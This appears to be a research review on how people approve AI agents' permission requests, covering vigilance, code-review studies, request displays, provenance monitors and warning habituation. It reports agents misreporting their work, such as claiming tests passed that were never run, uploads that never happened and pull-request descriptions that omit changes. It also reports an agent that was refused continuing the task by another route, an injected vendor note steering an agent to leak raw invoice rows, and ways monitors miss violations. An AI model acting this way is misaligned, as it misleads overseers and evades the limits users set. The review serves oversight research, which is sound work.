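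In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner used a simulated search of airport baggage to test whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this as a fourfold increase in misses and notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. One explanation it gives, which applies in some circumstances, is that people who almost always give the same answer start to give it faster and sometimes answer before they have seen the target.

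*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises a later study in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not improve detection, nor did adding a second searcher. The only change that helped was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback on each answer. These bursts also increased false alarms, which for an approver would mean refusing more harmless requests.

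Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer another reason why extra seconds may not help. They recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare targets. An approver can likewise spend 33 seconds on a request without paying attention to it.

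All of this research concerns images, whereas judging a request usually means comparing a few facts, so the fourfold increase may not carry over. Even a smaller increase would matter when interpreting experiments on AI agents. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half of the requests broke the user's instructions, and in Yan's, 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the task. If only one request in a hundred is dangerous at work, people there probably approve a larger share of the dangerous ones than either study found.

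### Active reviewers who miss the fault

Time and attention are not enough if an approver looks in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a programming agent and asked them to complete six short tasks, in two rounds of three. The participants reviewed code the agent had already written, which is more like inspecting a finished result than approving a single action. They also had far better conditions than most approvers, since they could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples, question the agent and take as long as they liked.

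Each round had one task where the agent's code was correct, one where it had an obvious defect and one where it had a silent defect. Participants' work had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in. The obvious defects failed these checks and came with a comment pointing to the problem. The silent defects passed, but the instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

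| Task | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Build attendance lists | Dropped members who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report the status of machines | Kept the first reading for a machine instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept the first request in the file instead of the earliest one made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
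| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Calculate members' bills | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Overall, participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they submitted faulty code and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing the first-round results did not make their confidence ratings more accurate in the second round.

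Few of these failures came from doing nothing, since participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory ones in 65 of the 71 cases. But many of those checks could not have exposed the defect. In 23 cases the checks were generic, with participants rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In another 5, they tested a reasonable but unrelated risk. Checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases. In 5 of those, the participant looked at the evidence but did not recognise what it meant. Participants recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed the defect in two more cases without this kind of targeted testing.

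The billing task shows how specific a useful check has to be. Testing a cancelled charge was relevant but would not reveal the error, because the faulty program handled cancellations correctly. A participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero, or find the error by reading the code. One participant who relied on the compulsory checks and some test cases said afterwards, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

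An approver can make the same mistake with the invoice email. They might confirm that the auditor's address is right, that report.csv exists and that the agent has permission to send email. None of these checks would reveal the raw invoice rows, but the approver would look diligent if judged by the number of clicks or how long the request stayed open.

Participants in the experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Those who found a defect also had to repair it, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped the others. Successful participants spent a larger share of their time not typing, and may have been reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

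Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results correctly more often, though they were no more likely to make extra checks.

People seemed to pay closer attention after an obvious failure, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so the difference is suggestive at best. The tasks were also short and artificial, and success varied from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, so 39% is not a general rate at which people catch agents' mistakes.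 Still, participants knew that errors were possible and met some kind of defect in four of the six tasks, which gave them more reason to be suspicious than people who review mostly correct work.

### What approvers report

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests at work, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some concentrate on one part of the request, with 31.8% checking which file it names and 25.2% looking mainly at the command or title.

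About three-quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Looking harder at requests that seem dangerous is a sensible way to ration time, but it works only if the danger is visible in the request. The invoice email would not prompt a closer look for either reason.

One practitioner complained in an interview that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. At that rate, an approver would get 360 requests an hour. Reviewing them would take 48 minutes at Yan's pace and more than three hours at the pace of the fuller display. Another interviewee said there was no way to go through all the requests.

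Refusing a request can create more work for the approver, because the agent may try another way to reach the same goal. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits they had tried to set.

Approvers never see some of what agents do. Programming agents increasingly start sub-agents, which take on parts of a task and can run in parallel. One interviewee said it was impossible to see what the sub-agents were doing or which instructions they were following. Reading more slowly can help with the requests that appear, but not with actions the software never shows. Running agents in parallel also increases the number of requests. If four agents each ask 15 times an hour, one person has 60 requests an hour to review.

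These figures are self-reported, and the survey drew on volunteers from professional networks and online communities. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent, since 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Nearly three-quarters of survey respondents thought they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. Given how confident Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were about faulty code, those who report careful reading probably include people who would miss a dangerous request.

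### Setting a workload

Because requests differ so much in difficulty, a limit on their number alone would mean little. It is more useful to add up the time each kind needs. Suppose an agent makes 59 requests in an hour: 50 routine file edits, 8 emails and one request to run an unfamiliar 40-line script. With 8 seconds for each edit, 33 seconds for each email and 18 seconds for each line of the script, the total is:

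```
(50 × 8 + 8 × 33 + 40 × 18) ÷ 60 ≈ 23 minutes
```

The script takes 12 of those minutes, more than the other 58 requests together. An organisation that wants a person to spend at most 15 minutes an hour on approvals could send them about 27 of the 33-second requests each hour. If the script is also sent in that hour, there is time for only 5 of the 33-second requests.

Approvers need different amounts of time to review a request. An organisation can estimate how long its own approvers need by giving them realistic requests, with dangerous ones included only rarely, and recording how long they take when their unsafe approval rate is acceptably low. It should also schedule breaks, since a workload that someone can handle for 20 minutes may be too much for two hours. Some approvers may never reach an acceptable rate, however long they take. For example, more time will not help someone who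 cannot read Python review a Python script, so that request should go to someone who can.

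## What the request shows and how it changes decisions

A programmer who reads Python fluently can still approve a harmful script if the request shows only the script's name. Time and skill help an approver only when the relevant facts are on the screen or a click away. In experiments, people made fewer mistakes when the request included more of those facts, but long lists of steps and tidy summaries also led them to approve actions they should have questioned.

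### From a short description to a stated consequence

A request can contain five kinds of information, each covering something the others leave out. The table adds them one at a time to the invoice request.

| Added to the request | What the approver learns | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | The agent wants to email a report to the auditor | Which file, and which address |
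| Exact arguments | The file is report.csv, and the address is the auditor's | What the user allowed, and what the file contains |
| Original instruction | The auditor should get summary totals only | Whether report.csv contains only totals |
| History | The agent selected raw invoice rows and later wrote report.csv | The connection between those steps and this email |
| Stated consequence | The email would give the auditor a file made from raw rows | Proof that the statement is true |

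Many real requests show nothing beyond the second row. A sample request in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, a note that the command requires approval, and the possible answers. The description is clear and the command is exact, but `npm test` runs whatever the project's settings define as its tests. If the agent had changed that definition earlier, the approver would need the history to know about the change.

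An approver who has the instruction and the full history has enough information to recognise the problem with report.csv. But the history lists events in time order, and most of them may be unrelated to the attachment. Stating the consequence identifies the relevant events and connects them. It also creates a risk, because an approver who trusts a false statement may allow something they would have refused based on the log.

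### Commands that hide their effects

An approver who sees the exact command may still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, including 205 issues filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 158 of the 290 reports, an agent was confirmed to have done harm, such as deleting a home directory or overwriting source code. The others demonstrated an attack or described a weakness.

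The researchers looked for causes in the model, the software around it and the user's review. User review contributed to 105 reports, of which 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative requests, with some involving both. Uninformative requests were a much less common cause than the surrounding software, which contributed to 218 reports, or the model, which contributed to 168. The collection can't show how often uninformative requests lead to harm, because people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong.

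Some commands are too short to show what they will do. Besides `python3 setup.py`, the researchers give the example of `cargo build`, a routine command that turns source code into a working program. If the project relies on a component that an attacker has tampered with, the command can also read the user's private login key and change their system settings, while the approver sees only `cargo build`.

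Other commands are uninformative because they are long. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file. Codex requested permission to run a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched the file for both words. A plain sentence describing the one-word change would have been faster to read. The request also included an option to let Codex run the editing command in future without asking, so a user who gave up on reading the request could easily approve much more than this one change.

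The researchers propose asking people about effects instead of commands. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, lets an agent run commands but holds back the changes until the user has seen which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. Reading a secret is irreversible, so before the agent reads a sensitive file, YoloFS asks the user for permission and names the file. During the malicious build, the user would see a request to read their login key, which is much easier to refuse than a request to run `cargo build`.

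In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the goal, and YoloFS held them for the user's decision. These results measure what agents noticed, and people might do better or worse with the same list. The method also works only for files, so it could show that the agent had created report.csv, but the harm in the invoice case comes from sending it.

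### Local and cumulative violations

In the full version of the invoice example by Hossain and colleagues, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions. The agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. When the agent asks to send the file, the tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. The email breaks the user's instruction only because of how the agent made the attachment.

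The email is therefore a cumulative violation. A local violation, by contrast, is evident from the pending call and its arguments. If the agent had asked to send report.csv to an address the user had prohibited, an approver who knew about the prohibition could recognize the violation from the address alone. A designer can prevent many local violations by displaying the recipient prominently, but this wouldn't stop the agent from sending the raw rows, because the auditor is the right recipient.

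The Cumulative Consent Ledger, a proposed display, starts with the user's instruction, word for word. It then shows the file's history and a card with the exact tool, file and recipient. These details come from a separate recorder rather than the agent's own description, and the system checks them again if they change after approval.

The request shows the consequence directly above the buttons: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." A second sentence adds that the email would transfer this file to the approved auditor. The approver can open the two highlighted events that support the statement. The display doesn't label the email a violation, so the approver still has to compare the consequence with the instruction.

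### An experiment with four displays

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. After two practice rounds, each participant decided on 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions. Six of each participant's requests were harmless and six broke the user's instructions. The requests came from tasks of up to 12 steps involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

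| Display | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Plus exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Plus instruction and chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts in the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

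Comprehension is the share of questions about the request that participants answered correctly. Workload is a score from a standard questionnaire on how demanding participants found the task, and higher scores mean a more demanding task.

Participants who saw only a short description approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. The unsafe approval rate fell by 30.8 percentage points between the simplest display and the ledger, and 22.5 of those points came from adding facts. But people who saw the log took more than twice as long as those who saw only the description and found the work much more demanding.

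Legitimate approvals also fell, by about six points, but participants became better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Their d′, which measures this ability, was about 1.26 with the short description, 1.45 with exact arguments, 1.60 with the log and 1.77 with the ledger. These figures are rough because they pool the answers of 20 people per display.

The most interesting comparison is between the log and the ledger, because they contain the same facts. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for the task, its length, the order of the requests and differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under their statistical model, runs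 from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Because this interval includes zero, the experiment doesn't establish that reorganising the facts prevents unsafe approvals.

With the ledger, adjusted comprehension was 5.1 points higher and adjusted legitimate approvals were 1.7 points lower, but these differences are also too uncertain to rule out no effect. The evidence that the ledger made decisions faster is a little better. People took about 5.4 seconds less, with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

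Hossain and colleagues also report that the ledger made people's confidence more accurate, using a measure called the Brier score:

```
Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²
```

The outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. The score was 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the ledger. However, the score also improves when people are right more often, even if they are no better at judging how sure to be. Participants made the correct decision 77.5% of the time with the log and 80.8% with the ledger. If they had always stated 77.5% confidence with the log and 80.8% with the ledger, their scores would have been 0.174 and 0.155. That difference of 0.019 is almost as large as the 0.021 in the experiment, so most of the improvement may come from the extra correct decisions.

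Participants approved fewer violations with the ledger than with the log, both cumulative (22 of 80, against 29) and local (7 of 40, against 10). When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 requests with either display. These groups are small and overlap, but the result is plausible. One sentence can connect raw rows to an attachment, but a file that passes through three other files and a shared folder may need a diagram.

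Half of all requests in the experiment were malicious. Suppose instead that only 10 of 1,000 requests were dangerous and that people approved the same percentages of dangerous and harmless requests. People using the ledger would stop about three more dangerous actions than people using the short description, and block about 58 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the dangerous actions would leak supplier records, but may not be if they would misplace a draft. In practice the percentages would probably change, because dangers would be rarer and the volunteers reviewed invented scenarios for only about 20 minutes.

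### Where a consequence statement comes from

Participants in the experiment saw correct consequence statements. In real use, software has to work them out, and an approver may never learn about a connection that the software misses.

The ledger's monitor keeps a family tree for each file. Whenever the agent reads some inputs and writes a new file, the monitor records the inputs, and everything they came from, as ancestors of the new file:

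```
ancestors(new file) ⊇ ancestors(input 1) ∪ ancestors(input 2) ∪ …
```

In words, the new file's ancestors include at least all the ancestors of its inputs. This rule is deliberately cautious, because the agent may have read an input without copying anything from it. Under this rule, ancestry alone can't settle the invoice case, because even a proper file of summary totals is calculated from raw invoice rows. The monitor therefore also has to distinguish copying the rows from adding them up. "Built from raw invoice rows" could describe either, so a careful approver would want to open the supporting event, which records that the agent selected the raw rows themselves.

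Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, on 120 cases that broke the user's instructions and 120 harmless ones. It identified 107 of the violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked evidence for the other six. It wrongly flagged five harmless cases. It caught 38 of 40 local violations but only 69 of 80 cumulative ones, which people also find hard to spot.

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations caught, of 80 | False alerts, of 120 |
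|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 5 |
| Without links between files | 48 | 6 |
| Without comparison to the user's instruction | 30 | 15 |
| Without a memory of earlier steps | 16 | 3 |
| Complete, but with some events unrecorded | 51 | 8 |

The monitor missed more violations and raised more false alerts when it wasn't given the user's instruction. A general warning that an email contains business data would therefore be a poor substitute for comparing the email with what this user asked for. Gaps in the record also seriously harmed the monitor's performance, and companies that connect an agent to many outside services may well have such gaps. An approval request should distinguish "no violation found" from "not enough evidence to tell", as the monitor does.

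### Long lists and small errors

The logs in the ledger experiment covered at most 12 steps, but real sessions are often much longer. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used programming agents and found a median of 59 actions per session.

Three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) show how people can miss an agent's errors in longer records. The agent, Magentic-UI, searches websites, fills in forms and describes each step as it goes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They mostly judged finished answers instead of pending actions, but like an approver checking a long history, they had to find one wrong step.

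In the initial study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could read the agent's descriptions, look at screenshots and take over the browser. The person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

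The errors were small but changed the result. One participant asked for garlic puffs and fries along with the pizza, and believed a log entry that listed three items in the basket when there were only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's pass and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. Participants found the descriptions repetitive and tiring to read, especially when they came back to a task after doing something else.

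Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a specification. The specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum visitor would bring no guests. Participants judged three answers with each display, two wrong and one right.

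| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. The participants' reasons are more revealing. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked sensible. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." The flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows that the agent took reasonable steps but not what happened at each one. An outline plan of the invoice task has the same weakness.

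But participants still needed to see some of the process. Several found the specification disjointed, and participants went back to the agent's full record eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the explanation with links. They wanted an overview that led directly to the details.

### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built such a display. It listed the requirements and assumptions beside the agent's record. Clicking one opened the relevant screenshot and passage of text. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the answer was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong.

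Participants were right in 72.9% of cases with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one. With 48 judgements per display, that is a difference of two judgements, too small to show a real improvement. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not reduce false approvals. The two extra correct judgements came from participants rejecting fewer right answers.

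The new display did seem to make checking faster. Participants who correctly recognised a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with it and 271 with the ordinary one. The study was small, so even this difference could be due to chance.

Participants were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one. For an organisation, this is arguably worse than no change, because approvers who feel confident will not ask a colleague for a second opinion, which they might do if they felt unsure.

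The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers prepared them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Participants who trusted the ticks were relying on the agent's assessment of its own work. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they relied on automatic checks that a faulty program had passed.

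The ledger differs in both respects, since its facts come from a separate record and the approver reaches the verdict. That may be why the ledger experiment found no sign of the same false confidence, but this is only a guess, because the two studies used different tasks and measures and nobody has yet compared the designs directly. Hossain and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is to give approvers deliberately wrong or incomplete consequence statements and see how many they catch.

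### Why a summary needs evidence

Many requests rely on the agent's description of its own work, so the accuracy of those descriptions matters. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 sets of changes submitted for review by programming agents. An automatic score flagged 1.7% of the descriptions as clear mismatches, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The true figure may be higher, because the score caught only 55% of the mismatches people had marked in a test sample.

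The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes it had not made, and in 22.0% it left out or played down significant ones. Omissions are more dangerous for an approver, who can notice when a claimed change is missing from the code but has no reason to look for a change the description leaves out.

An accurate summary can also leave out a lot. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the agent's final report mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since a report listing all 59 actions would be as long as the log. The errors they found are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" when the log showed that it had searched the test files without running them. Another claimed to have uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload.

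When the agent's actions differed from its original plan, the reports also tended to match the plan more closely than the actions. Nobody has checked whether approval requests do the same, but it would be a problem in the invoice case, where an agent that had planned to write a summary report might still call report.csv a summary after filling it with raw rows.

Asking a second language model to check the summary isn't a complete solution. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small model compare agents' claims with the logs, then checked 99 of its judgements by hand. The model accepted 66 of the claims, but they found support for only 36.

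People are also unlikely to notice a misleading agent without help. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that an attacker had manipulated. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong. Some participants saw security warnings, but these often increased their trust in the agent. Li and colleagues concluded that a warning should interrupt people's work and make it easy to check the facts.

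People can check a request easily only if each claim comes with the right evidence. A record of the tool call can confirm that the agent sent an email or edited a file, but not that the tests pass or that a file contains only totals, because those are claims about results. For a claim about a result, the request should link to the step that verified it or say that there was no such step.

More detail helps when the approver doesn't already know it and it could change their answer. It helps to show the auditor's address if the agent might use the wrong one, and the instruction if the approver didn't write it. Detail gets in the way when the approver has to search through it for the one line that matters, as participants did with Magentic-UI's descriptions. A designer can put such detail behind a summary that expands on request. Wang and colleagues found this design in GitHub Copilot's agent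 mode and in Cursor, another programming tool.

According to Salerno and colleagues, software practitioners care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. Hossain and colleagues' displays address the first concern and part of the third. Their experiment did not test the effect of telling people that an action can't be undone, which would be easy to add to a request to send an email.

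For the invoice email, the best evidence is the attachment itself. A preview of its first five rows, placed under the user's words "summary totals only", would show individual invoices instead of totals. The approver could see the mismatch in a few seconds without trusting the agent, the monitor or the file name.

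## How repeated requests make approval a habit

A preview of report.csv helps only if the approver looks at it. Someone who has already approved forty harmless emails from the same agent may recognise the request and press "y" before reading any of the preview. Psychologists use the term habituation for the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. Habituation can lead a once careful approver to approve requests reflexively, without judging them, even when the screen shows all the information they need.

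### How the reflex forms

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) applied a 1970 theory of habituation to computer warnings. According to this theory, people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it. Each time they see a similar warning, they unconsciously compare it with the model. If it matches, they rely on the model and pay less attention to the screen. If something looks new, their attention returns. A break also restores some attention, because the memory fades.

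Suppose an agent sends emails to suppliers all morning. The approver reads the first request in full, presses "y" and hears of no problem. By the fifth request, they know where the address appears and expect it to be right. By the twentieth, they press "y" as soon as they see the familiar box. They then do the same when the request to send report.csv appears in that box.

Repetition alone can reduce attention, but approvers also come to believe that such requests are safe because they see no bad consequences. Researchers call this the "crying wolf" effect. Approvers may be wrong, because they may never find out that an email they approved leaked raw invoice rows. Even with perfect feedback, a run of safe approvals is weak evidence against rare dangers. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, an approver has an 82% chance of getting none in the first 200.

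Habituation also differs from tiredness, though people use "approval fatigue" for both. Tiredness makes an approver less careful with every request, but a habituated approver pays attention again when a request looks different.

### Brain scans and an app store

Researchers can watch habituation develop with functional MRI, which estimates brain activity from changes in blood flow and oxygen. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning and kept falling with later viewings.

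An alarming message doesn't seem to prevent this. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, six times each. They mixed in 20 other screens that appeared only once, to check that any decline in response was not just tiredness. Some brain areas responded more strongly to the warnings than to the ordinary screens, but in those areas the response to both faded at a similar rate. Activity increased in areas that other studies have linked to inattention, which may mean people's minds were wandering.

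Vance and colleagues followed 15 people over a working week. Each day, they lay in a scanner and viewed 260 images of warnings and ordinary software, each for three seconds. They rated how serious each warning was while a camera tracked their eyes. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

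These experiments measured attention, not decisions, and someone who recognises a warning may need only a glance to respond correctly. Nobody sees 260 such images a day in ordinary life, either. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 102 students used their own Android phones for three working weeks.

The students had to install and rank three apps a day from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had passed a quiz on these rules and had been warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

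Students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps at the start and 64% after three weeks. Among those whose warnings always looked the same, the rejection rate fell to 55%. They had seen fewer than five warnings a day on average, and about a third of all warnings listed a forbidden permission.

The researchers' statistical model shows how a small effect accumulates. For students with the unchanging warning, and leaving out the recovery after a break, the odds of rejecting a forbidden app after n warnings were roughly:

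```
odds = 8.0 × e^(−0.027 × n)
```

Each warning reduced the odds of rejection by less than 3%, but the average student saw about 71 warnings, enough to lower the chance of rejection from 89% to 54%. After a break of at least a day, the odds of rejection were about 2.2 times higher than without the break.

An agent that asks 60 times an hour makes 71 requests in just over an hour, with no night's rest in between. Vance and colleagues caution that habituation may develop differently when the same number of warnings is packed into a shorter time, so the attention the students lost over three weeks may not predict how much approvers lose in an hour.

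### The same reaction to a new warning

Habituation to one message can carry over to another that a person has never seen, which psychologists call generalisation. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this with 600 people recruited online. Participants had ten seconds to decide whether each picture of Batman was a photograph or a cartoon. After each picture, they had to click "continue" to dismiss a box showing their score. At some point, a security message appeared instead, apparently from a website the task had loaded.

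For half the participants, the security message came after the first picture, before they had seen any score boxes. The rest saw 14 score boxes first. The researchers used four security messages, two of which looked like the score box. These are the shares of people who clicked through each message, calculated from the odds in the researchers' model:

| Security message | Resembles the score box | Clicked through with no earlier boxes | Clicked through after 14 boxes |
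|---|---|---|---|
| A site wants to know your location | Closely | 25% | 46% |
| A site wants to install a browser extension | Fairly closely | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program file | No | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet that contains macros | No | 13% | 8% |

Acceptance rose only for the two messages that resembled the score box. The evidence of a rise is stronger for the location request than for the extension, and the fall in acceptance for the spreadsheet could be due to chance. To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a duck instead of a security message. People reacted to the duck about as quickly after 14 boxes as after none, so general tiredness is an unlikely explanation. But they may have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

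A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study of generalisation. It argues that generalisation is unconscious, so it can occur even in people who could tell a warning from a routine notification if asked.

Agents give users many chances to form this habit, because software designers normally value consistency. In OpenAI's sample program, every request begins with "Approve", names a tool and ends with "[y/N]". A user who approves calendar lookups all morning is therefore practising the same response that would approve an email they have never seen. Changing the wording of the request may not be enough to break the habit. Vance and colleagues' 2018 review describes a 2013 experiment in which people clicked through the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its message changed, only 14% noticed immediately.

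### When it makes sense not to read

Some inattention is reasonable. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who ignore security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Following the advice takes every user some effort every day, while only a few would ever suffer the harm it prevents. If an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, advice that takes more than about one second a day wastes more time than the attack does. As far as Herley could tell, every warning that ordinary users saw about a website's security certificate was a false alarm.

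The same reasoning applies to a single approval request:

```
reading pays when p × d × L > c
```

Here p is the chance that the request is harmful, d is how much reading increases the chance of stopping a harmful request, L is the loss if it goes ahead, and c is the cost of reading. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and reading raises the chance of catching it by 50 percentage points. Reading takes 30 seconds, which costs $0.50 if the approver's time is worth $60 an hour. If the harm would cost $2,000, reading is worth:

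```
1/1,000 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $1.00
```

That is twice what reading costs. If the harm would cost only $200, reading is worth $0.10, and the approver would do better to approve without reading. Reading breaks even at a loss of $1,000.

A company can't ask approvers to read every request carefully and also expect them to use their time well, unless most requests could cause a substantial loss. A sensible approver would skim the $200 requests and read the $2,000 ones, but can do this only if the difference is obvious before they start reading. Better disclosure can change some terms of the formula and help the approver estimate the others:

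| Term | What disclosure can do |
|---|---|
| p, the chance of harm | It can't make the agent safer, but it can reveal that this request is riskier than usual, for example because the recipient is new |
| d, the gain from reading | It can raise d by showing the facts that distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one |
| L, the loss | It can't reduce the loss, but it can state who would be affected and whether anyone could undo the action |
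| c, the cost of reading | It can lower c by putting the important facts first and leaving out the rest |

If a request shows only a file name and the danger lies in the file's contents, d is close to zero. Reading such a request is a waste of time even if the possible loss is enormous, and an approver who stops reading has correctly learned that the screen doesn't show the danger. If a redesign cuts reading time from 30 seconds to 10 and leaves d unchanged, the break-even loss falls from $1,000 to about $333.

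Hossain and colleagues' experiment gives a more realistic example. With the Cumulative Consent Ledger, people took about 17 seconds longer per request than with the short description and stopped 31 percentage points more of the unsafe requests. At $60 an hour, the extra time costs $0.28 per request. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, the ledger saves money when the average loss from an approved unsafe request is above about $900. But people using the ledger also refused about 6 points more of the harmless requests, which the formula leaves out. If each mistaken refusal wastes a minute, the break-even loss rises to about $1,100.

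Whether it is reasonable to approve a request without reading it also depends on whose losses are counted. Herley points out that banks usually covered their customers' losses from online fraud, so the customers had little to gain from being careful. Similarly, an employee who approves the invoice email without reading it saves their own time, while the suppliers and the company bear any harm. This may be reasonable for the employee even if it does more harm than good overall.

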